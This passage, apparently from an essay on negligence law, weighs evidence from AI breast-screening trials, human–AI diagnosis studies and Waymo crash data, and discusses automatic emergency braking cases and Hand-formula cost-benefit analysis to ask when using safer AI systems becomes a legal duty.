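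The software's specificity was slightly worse than the first reader's, at 94.3 per cent against 95.2. For every 1,000 women screened, it found nearly two more cancers and wrongly flagged about nine more healthy women. Most patients would probably think that a good trade. In the NHS a second radiologist also reads the scan, so many of the extra flags would not lead to further tests. When the researchers simulated using the AI in place of the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7 per cent and reading time fell by 32 per cent.

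A simulation cannot show how radiologists would react to the software's marks. They might dismiss a correct one, or trust the software when it is wrong. Some studies of stored scans also leave out most of the population. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers were found between screenings. These women were in a similar position to the man with the missed tumour, but because they all had cancer, the study could not show how many healthy women the software would have wrongly flagged.

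### The Swedish screening trial

Lång went on to lead the trial that provides the best evidence so far, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on mammograms that scored 8 or more they could also see any areas the software had marked as suspicious.

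*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening's findings and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

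| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

(The interval cancers and the recalled women without cancer are calculated from the published rates and totals.)

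Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, a 29 per cent higher detection rate, with only seven more false alarms. Radiologists also did 44 per cent fewer readings. Few precautions in the older cases brought so much benefit for so little burden. The tugboat owner had to buy a radio and maintain it. A hospital also has to pay for the AI software, but the software reduces its radiologists' work.

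The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse than standard screening, and it did. But the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. A lawyer could accurately tell a court that AI did no worse than two radiologists on this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

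The table also shows that AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the period that followed. Chance may explain part of the difference. Many of the other 65 or so were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, so those women were treated earlier. Some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Finding such cancers would also raise the sensitivity figure without benefiting patients.

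*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports an expert panel's view that the extra detection was a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This seems right for most of them. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. The other 23 were at an earlier stage, and about half of those were of the most aggressive grade. If the panel is right, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening. Neither paper reports whether fewer women died.

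MASAI tested radiologists working with AI. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, including those with the lowest risk scores, so the trial does not show what would have happened if the software had cleared scans on its own. It strongly supports a duty to use AI in a screening programme like Sweden's, but is very weak evidence for a duty to delegate to AI. It also shows little about a duty to follow the AI, since the radiologists were free to disagree with its marks and the published results do not separate the cases where they did.

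It is also unclear which part of the arrangement helped. The radiologists might have benefited from the marks on the images, or from having more time for the riskiest scans. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, used AI differently, as a third reader whose results the two radiologists did not see. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. A hospital that bought the same software as MASAI but used it differently could not assume it would get MASAI's results.

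Regulators sometimes allow AI to decide alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first autonomous AI system for diagnosis, which detects eye damage from diabetes. Evidence for delegating a task to AI has to come from tests of that task with no doctor involved, so a good result in breast screening does not show that AI can read chest scans alone.

Randomised trials have also supported AI assistance in colonoscopy, where software points out possible growths on live video. Colonoscopy and breast screening have the strongest evidence of benefit, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In both, the software looks for something specific in an image. The evidence is thinner for using AI in open-ended reasoning about a confusing set of symptoms.

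### Monitoring after a hospital installs the system

After a trial, hospitals use the software with new scanners, new staff and often a new version. The MASAI researchers tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and a hospital buying it in 2026 would probably get a newer one. The newer version is likely to be better, but nobody has tested it in a trial of that size. If courts insisted on a large trial of every release, they could wait indefinitely.

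The Google study shows why local checks are necessary. After testing the system on stored scans, the researchers ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the software flagged a mammogram. A hospital that used the old threshold would have gotten different results from the published ones and might not have noticed.

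Routine use can also provide evidence on a scale that few trials match. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the use of AI in Germany's screening programme, which normally requires two radiologists to read each scan independently. The European panel cites two studies without random assignment in which detection was 17 and 18 per cent higher with AI. In such studies, the women screened with AI, or the radiologists who used it, may have differed from the others. But the results are in the same direction as MASAI's, and they come from clinics that were not following a trial protocol.

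Monitoring can also show that a product does not work. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers later found that it predicted sepsis poorly. A hospital that had declined to buy the tool would have had a good defense to a claim that it was negligent not to use it, even though many other hospitals had it.

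### Doctor, software or both?

MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, but a court deciding who should make the final decision would also want to know how the AI does alone. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of doctors alone, AI alone, and the two combined for general diagnosis. The researchers used 2,133 written cases from an online platform, with 40,762 diagnoses from doctors ranging from trainees to senior specialists, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

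Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and the five together did better than 85 per cent of the doctors. But combining one doctor's answers with one model's was more accurate than using either alone, even though the doctor was usually the less accurate of the two, because they made different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In about a third of those cases, an individual doctor had named it, often first.

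Zöller and colleagues combined the doctors' and models' separate lists with a formula similar to a weighted vote. The doctors and models never discussed the cases, so the doctors could not abandon a right answer or dismiss the model's. The researchers thought their gains were probably the most a hospital could expect, partly because the platform's editors had chosen interesting cases. The models are also very old by the standards of late 2026. Adding a doctor improved the best model less than the worst, which suggests that doctors may now add less, at least on written cases.

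Doctors who see the AI's answer before deciding do not always make good use of it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected some of their mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestion, especially for extremely rare diseases. But they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one the AI had suggested.

This problem was seen before language models became common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The pair tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to underperform it when that was the AI. Most of the experiments used older systems and few participants were doctors, so the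 results are a reason for caution about pairing clinicians with AI but can't predict how it would work in a particular hospital.

One remedy is a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a doctor and an AI each reach an answer independently, and a second doctor comes in only if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. This method also lets the hospital keep a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer, which could matter a good deal in a lawsuit. It might also slow the loss of skill that some fear from heavy use of AI, since the doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

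### How an average advantage can mislead

An AI system can outperform doctors on average and still be no better for the patient who is suing. The most common reason is that the study compared the AI with doctors who lacked their usual support. The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 study could not look anything up, and doctors who could in a 2026 study scored much higher. Google's study mainly compared its AI with one radiologist, although NHS patients have two. A fair study would compare the AI with everything the defendant would have done without it, including asking a colleague.

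A trial can also compare AI with better care than the defendant provided. In MASAI's control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, while in the United States usually only one does. AI might help an American hospital more than it helped the Swedish ones, but MASAI does not measure that. Only one radiologist read the scan of the man with the missed tumour, so he would want a trial that compared single radiologists with and without AI on chest scans.

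A different patient population can change the results even if the software stays the same. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 500 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so nine flags in ten are right. In a screening programme where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so only one flag in 12 is right. Research hospitals often see populations like the first, and family doctors often see populations like the second. The same problem affects MAI-DxO, since nobody knows how it would handle the many patients in an ordinary clinic who have nothing seriously wrong.

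Berz warns that overall gains from software can also hide systematic harm to minorities. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cancer patients belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority, and that radiologists find 80 per cent of the cancers in both. A program that finds 88 per cent in the majority and 70 per cent in the minority would find 62 more cancers overall but miss 10 more in the minority. A minority patient could not use the average to show that the program would have found their tumour, and a doctor who knew the figures would have good reason not to trust the program for such patients.

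The best breast-screening studies have not found that AI works less well for some groups of women. The Google researchers found no systematic differences between demographic groups, and in MASAI the higher sensitivity held across ages and levels of breast density. But screening in MASAI detected only 600 cancers in total, so a small ethnic group might have had only a handful, too few to show whether the software worked equally well for them.

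The most worrying possibility is a rare but severe error, which average accuracy can hide because it counts a missed emergency the same as a missed sprain. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested programs that predict which intensive care patients will die, so that staff can act in time. In one of the datasets used to train the programs, 86.8 per cent of the patients survived, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 86.8 per cent of the time without ever raising an alarm.

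With advice from doctors, the team made up test cases of patients whose vital signs were dangerously abnormal or getting worse. The programs failed to recognise 66 per cent of the injuries in these cases. They had been trained on records that included few such patients, and had not been given the basic medical knowledge that such readings mean a patient is in danger. These were small research models that worked from tables of measurements, so the figure does not apply to current language models or commercial products. The method is still worth copying, because a hospital could test software this way before buying it, using only a few hundred invented patients and some doctors' time.

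Language models have a different reliability problem. They can get a question right and then get nearly the same question wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, and grouped them into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. But when passing a set required getting all four variants right on four tries each, they passed only 86 per cent of the sets on average.

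Small differences in ordinary accuracy became large on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when it had to be right every time. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Inconsistent answers are easier to fix, because a hospital could run the software several times and send any disagreement to a doctor. Repetition does not help with questions that the model always gets wrong.

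The test was not medical, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that some model had already failed. Still, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, often by miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. That is a reason to be cautious about showing a scan to a general-purpose chatbot, but not about specialised programs like the one in MASAI, which Kelly and colleagues did not test.

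People are inconsistent too. Individual human testers got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try, and nobody asked them to answer each question four times. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may miss a tumour she would have seen in the morning. Comparing an AI's consistency with perfection would therefore be unfair, as Microsoft's first test was to the doctors.

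## How strong is the evidence that driverless cars are safer, and who would have to use them?

Unlike the best medical evidence, which concerns doctors working with software, the best evidence about driving comes from taxis with no driver. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs these taxis in several American cities, and they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on similar streets. The law has moved much more slowly, and most of the litigation so far concerns a much simpler device, a brake that works automatically when the driver fails to react.

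### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the safety data that Waymo publishes. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They were in about 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with an expected 1,024, which is 82 per cent fewer. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent fewer than expected.

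These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. They leave out crashes that a Waymo may have helped cause without touching another vehicle, but the police records for human drivers have the same gap.

| Injury crashes over the same distance | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
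| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo, since a separate study found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. A car's software can do little to prevent it from being hit from behind, although braking more sharply than other drivers expect could contribute.

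The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo then makes two adjustments. The first allows for crashes that people don't report to the police, which American regulators estimate is the case for 32 per cent of injury crashes. Waymo has to report all of its own crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

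The second adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. This matters a lot because the human rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human benchmark was 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

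Waymo's own staff did this analysis, and the company has an interest in the result. But they used crash reports that federal law requires Waymo to file, and they publish the mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applied the same method to 56.7 million miles. The main result has hardly changed since Waymo's comparison at 7.1 million miles, which found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes.

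### An independent check

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers started with the reports that driverless car companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates and read each description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They assumed a person would have done so if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone had complained of pain and left the scene.

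Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars were in 64 of those that passed while driving themselves over about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, although the two teams built their comparisons differently. According to the abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, the automated vehicles were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

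The results for individual cities are less reliable. IIHS found that Waymo did 4 per cent worse in Austin, on a small sample, and that its advantage elsewhere was smallest in San Francisco, at 35 per cent. In Waymo's data, San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90 per cent. The two analyses count different kinds of crash over different periods, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. A court would do better to rely on the combined figures than on those for the city where the accident happened.

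These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. The pattern is consistent with Waymo's, but it can't show whether any other company's cars are safer than human drivers. A firm accused of negligence for not using a rival system could fairly reply that nobody had shown that system to be safe.

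### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA calls this standard "way too low". The comparison makes sense for a government that wants fewer crashes, but it would be wrong for a lawsuit against a taxi company whose drivers were sober and experienced. The company would want to know whether Waymo was safer than those drivers, and no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers can show that.

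Rough arithmetic suggests that Waymo's cars would still be safer than careful drivers. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers do a tenth of the driving and have half of the injury crashes. The remaining, careful drivers would then have about 56 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Waymo has 18 per cent as many as the average driver, or about a third of the careful drivers' rate. Under the same assumptions, a system that was 40 per cent safer than the average driver would be slightly worse than the careful drivers.

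The age of people's cars explains very little of the difference in injury claims between human drivers and driverless cars, although many new cars have automatic brakes and other aids. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models.

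The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, which is a real gap because freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Driverless taxis also often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. That cannot explain much of the drop in injuries, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's data show that crashes that set off airbags fell as much as injuries did. Waymo's record also provides no evidence about driving in snow, which its cities rarely get, or about lorries.

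### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are what people care about most, and they are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how much driving would be needed in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND. They took the American death rate at the time, 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it would drive *n* miles without a death would be:

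e^(−r × n)

The more miles a fleet drives without a death, the less plausible it becomes that it is as dangerous as human drivers. To be 95 per cent confident that it is no worse, the fleet has to drive so many miles without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. If *r* is the human death rate per mile and *n* is the number of miles driven, that happens when *r* × *n* is about 3. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles.

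Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other cars. Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count that ignores fault has to include it, because the human death rate also includes people hit while stationary. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to pass the same test, and with two, about 578 million.

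The result also depends on the death rate used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would cut the number of death-free miles required to about 224 million. Both rates are national averages that include freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths where it operates, so it does not report them separately.

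Showing that a fleet is *better* than people usually takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take about 11 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate reliably. A larger improvement is much easier to detect. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 80 per cent below the human rate. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths on average, with only a 5 per cent chance of two or fewer. The safer fleet would cause about 1.3 on average, with an 87 per cent chance of two or fewer. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, and even at two million it would cover the remaining distance in about three years.

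A court would not have to wait that long, because civil claims depend on what is more likely than not, a much lower standard than 95 per cent confidence. A system that cut serious injuries by 95 per cent would probably reduce deaths too. Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo designed this test itself, so it deserves less weight than crash data from real roads.

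### Must a carmaker fit the safer device?

A duty to use safer driving technology could require carmakers to install it, businesses that run vehicles to buy it, or perhaps private drivers to stop driving. The law has developed furthest for carmakers, in cases about automatic emergency braking. This system monitors the road ahead, warns the driver of a likely collision, and brakes if the driver does not.

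In 2015 a Jeep going more than 60 miles per hour hit the back of Melissa Varela's car, which had stopped for traffic on an Arizona highway. The crash injured her and killed her four-year-old daughter, Vivian. The Jeep was a 2014 model without automatic braking. Chrysler made the system standard on two versions of the car and optional on two others, including this one. The system cost carmakers about $100, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Jeep can be sued over girl’s death in north Phoenix*. Varela's lawyer complained that buyers could get it only in a bundle with luxuries such as a moonroof and leather seats.

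Varela sued the manufacturer for negligence and defective design. The system was cheap and already on sale, which had counted heavily in the older cases about ships and trains. But the manufacturer's first defence was that federal law barred her claim.

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule called preemption. Negligence is mostly state law, so a jury's verdict that a carmaker should have fitted a device can conflict with a federal decision to make that device optional. The US Supreme Court has ruled on when such verdicts are preempted in two cases about older safety equipment.

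In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately allowed several kinds of restraint, including automatic seat belts, because they thought a mix would be safer than one system in every car. A verdict that required airbags would have defeated that plan, so the court blocked the claim. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger had died in a minivan seat that had a lap belt but no shoulder belt. Regulators had allowed either kind of belt mainly to keep costs down and did not think that variety itself made people safer, so the court let the claim go ahead.

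Arizona's judges at first disagreed about how this applied to automatic braking. In *Dashi v. Nissan* (2019), according to the law firm Osborn Maledon, an appeals court blocked a similar claim because the federal regulator had avoided fixed standards so that the technology could develop. The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022). NHTSA had refused in 2017 to require automatic braking, but mainly because voluntary efforts were working and a new rule would take years. It had not said that cars were better off without a requirement. The judges thought a verdict for Varela might help the regulator by pushing carmakers to include automatic braking in every version of a car.

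This reasoning seems right. If every refusal to regulate blocked lawsuits, carmakers would gain legal protection whenever the regulator declined to act because it had other priorities. But the court decided only that Varela could sue, not whether the company had been negligent. Arizona's constitution also protects the right to sue for injuries more strongly than the law of many states does.

Varela would also have had to show that automatic braking would have helped at that speed. Insurance Journal's *Arizona High Court Rules Jeep Can Be Sued Over Girl's Death* (2022) reports that the company blamed an inattentive driver and said automatic braking cannot prevent every crash. Varela's partial answer was that the system would at least have made the impact less severe.

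### The American braking rule

NHTSA finally adopted a mandatory standard in May 2024. It requires every new car and light truck to brake automatically to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians both by day and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. After carmakers objected, NHTSA made small corrections in November 2024 and rejected their other requests (Federal Register, 2024). An industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

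On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that current systems struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the change in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the group called it an "unnecessary delay" and found it odd that the government was also speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still applies.

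Basic automatic braking has become standard without any law requiring it. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95 per cent of their new cars and light trucks, and they met the last deadline this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system could qualify by taking only 10 miles per hour off the car's speed in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour, and many current systems do far better.

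A carmaker that sold a family car in 2026 without automatic braking would therefore be going against industry custom and would have a weak defence. Future lawsuits will probably be about automatic brakes that worked badly. If a car sold in 2027 has automatic brakes that fail to detect a pedestrian at night, the carmaker could argue that the government deliberately gave the industry until 2031 to solve this problem, so a verdict against it would conflict with federal policy, as in *Geier*.

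That argument would be stronger than Chrysler's was, because this time NHTSA has given a safety reason for the delay, which is that cars might brake when nothing is there. But a deadline for every car does not mean that no car could do better sooner. The court in *Greenlee* did not let a railway rely on the extended deadline for automatic couplers, and a carmaker whose rivals had already solved the problem at a similar price would have a weak case for relying on this one.

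### Must a business buy it?

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) limits the 2024 rule to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, which excludes heavy lorries. Regulators had proposed a separate rule for those in 2023 but had not adopted it when they issued the one for cars. A haulage firm can therefore choose whether to order new lorries with automatic brakes.

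The firm is much like the owner of the *T.J. Hooper*, who could have bought working radios for his tugs. It could lose even if many of its competitors had also bought lorries without automatic brakes. It might argue that a careful driver does not need the brakes, as the owner of the *Portland Trader* successfully argued about radar. But automatic brakes are meant for moments when a driver is not careful, and a firm with hundreds of drivers knows that some of them will be tired or distracted on any given day.

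Preemption should also be less of an obstacle than it was for Varela. A verdict against a haulage firm would not require any manufacturer to change how it builds lorries, and manufacturers could still offer them with and without the brakes. A court might still see a conflict if regulators had deliberately left the choice to buyers for safety reasons.

Even so, there seems to be no leading appeal decision on whether a firm was negligent for buying lorries without automatic brakes, most likely because injured people seldom need one. If a lorry driver carelessly runs into a queue of traffic, the employer has to pay for the driver's negligence anyway. The lack of automatic brakes matters mainly when the driver did nothing wrong, for example after a sudden heart attack, or when the victim's lawyers want to show jurors that the company itself cut corners. That argument may increase the damages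 without a ruling on whether the firm had a duty to buy the brakes.

It would be much harder to argue that a taxi firm was negligent for using human drivers at all. The evidence that Waymo is safer is better than the evidence for most safety devices was when courts began to require them. But Waymo uses its system in its own taxi service, so a rival firm could not simply have bought it, just as Northwest Airlines could not have bought satisfactory radar in 1948.

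### Must people stop driving?

No court has found a private driver negligent merely for driving instead of letting a machine do it. Courts judge drivers against the standard of a competent human driver, and in the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) the court held even a learner to it. The law has never required people to perform better than a competent human can.

There are also few driverless cars for most people to buy. IIHS explains that the systems widely on sale, such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and brake but need the driver to watch the road constantly. Drivers get bored supervising them, and many trust them too much. Waymo's results do not support a duty to use such a system, because its cars do not rely on a passenger to take over.

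People who are drunk or exhausted already have a duty not to drive. Those who drive anyway have often said they had no other way home, and that excuse is much weaker in a city with cheap driverless taxis.

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard went much further in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017). They argued that it would be unethical to sell driverless cars while they were more dangerous than human drivers, but that the law should ban human driving once driverless cars were safer for *other* people on the road. They reasoned that a government would never license a robot that drove as if it were drunk, and that human drivers would be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots" compared with a much safer machine.

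Most liberal societies let adults risk their own lives, for example by climbing mountains, so a ban on human driving would be hard to justify if it protected only the drivers. But drivers also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as cyclists. We already accept this reasoning for drunk driving, and the safety gap between a sober driver and a machine may one day be larger than the gap between a drunk driver and a sober one today.

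The usual objection to requiring people to use driverless cars is that people value driving, and the law has never required everyone to take the safest option available. It allows 18-year-olds to drive, although they crash much more often than their parents, and it allows old cars whose brakes are poor by modern standards. It sets a maximum level of risk that everyone has to accept and leaves people free to choose within that limit. Many people would also object to depending on a company that records their journeys and can refuse to carry them.

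This reply shows that a safer alternative is not enough by itself to make driving wrong, but it leaves open whether the acceptable level of risk should change. Drink-driving limits have tightened as people became less willing to tolerate the deaths, and the same could happen to ordinary human driving.

The objections about access and cost seem stronger, at least for now. Waymo's published results cover five metropolitan areas. A ban would strand people in the countryside, where no driverless taxi operates, and Americans would have to replace most of their more than 280 million vehicles. Replacing them would be hardest for poorer people, who tend to have the oldest cars. But driverless cars would help many people who cannot drive now because they are blind, frail or too young. The objections also weaken as the cars get cheaper and spread to more places.

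Nyholm and Smids proposed a compromise in *Automated cars meet human drivers*. They argued that if automated driving becomes much safer, people should either switch to it or accept extra precautions when they drive, such as devices that limit speed or prevent a drunk person from starting the car. Negligence law could adopt this more easily than a ban on human driving, because a court would only have to find that a reasonable driver would have left the automatic brakes switched on.

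A duty to stop driving might also arise indirectly, through carmakers' liability. Marquette University Law School's *As We Approach our Autonomous Future* considers whether courts could come to see conventional cars as defective if driverless ones are much safer, and suggests that the early rulings in *Varela* make this possible. Carmakers might then stop selling conventional cars for fear of being sued, and people would lose the option of driving without any court or parliament having decided that they should. That would be a poor way to make such a large change, since a jury hears about one crash and not about the people who depend on their cars. Courts would probably avoid this by treating a driverless car as a different product rather than a better version of the same one.

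Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer overall. The first requirement is stricter than Waymo's comparison because it excludes drunk and reckless drivers, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver might fail it.

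The Act does not require anyone to use an authorised vehicle, but it gives people a reason to. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. Someone who switches the system off and drives becomes responsible again for their own mistakes.

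## How do costs and benefits weigh up when the safer system also makes mistakes?

Most of the safety devices in the older cases did little harm of their own. A radio or an automatic coupler might fail to help, but it rarely hurt anyone who would otherwise have been safe. An AI system that reads scans will lead to biopsies for some healthy people, and a car that brakes automatically will sometimes brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. A court applying Learned Hand's test has to count these harms as part of the burden, as with the caesareans that followed false alarms from fetal monitors.

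### Counting harm on both sides

Since only the harm that a system prevents counts in its favour, Hand's comparison for an AI system becomes:

C < (P₀ − P₁) × L

P₀ is the probability of harm without the system, P₁ is the probability with it, L is the size of the loss, and C is the full cost of using the system for one case. Failing to use the system is negligent if C is less than (P₀ − P₁)L, the expected loss that using it would prevent.

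Besides the price, the training and the false alarms, C includes installing the system, checking that it works locally and any new kind of harm it causes. Including the tumours that the system misses would count them twice, because they are already in P₁.

Perry (2023) gives the usual modern statement of the Hand formula, which counts only the burden a precaution places on the person who should have taken it. That is too narrow here, because much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the healthy patient who has a biopsy. A hospital owes that patient a duty of care too, so a court should count the patient's burden.

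### An invented example

Suppose a hospital reads 50,000 scans a year. Without AI, missed diagnoses seriously harm 4 patients in every 10,000, with a loss of $1,000,000 per case. With AI, they harm 3 in every 10,000. AI therefore prevents one $1,000,000 loss in every 10,000 scans, an average saving of $100 a scan.

The software costs $5 a scan. Installation, training and safety checks cost $400,000 a year, or $8 a scan. For every 1,000 people scanned, the system sends 15 extra healthy people for further tests, at $1,000 each in money, time and worry, which adds $15 a scan. One patient in 50,000 has a complication from an unnecessary biopsy, a loss of $100,000, which adds $2. The full cost is $30 a scan, well below $100, so the hospital is negligent if it does not use the system.

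But the figure of 3 in 10,000 comes from a trial and may be low by chance. Suppose the evidence cannot rule out a rate as high as 3.8 in 10,000. At that rate, the saving would be only $20 a scan, less than the full cost, and the conclusion would reverse. The hospital would spend $1.5 million a year to spare one patient instead of five.

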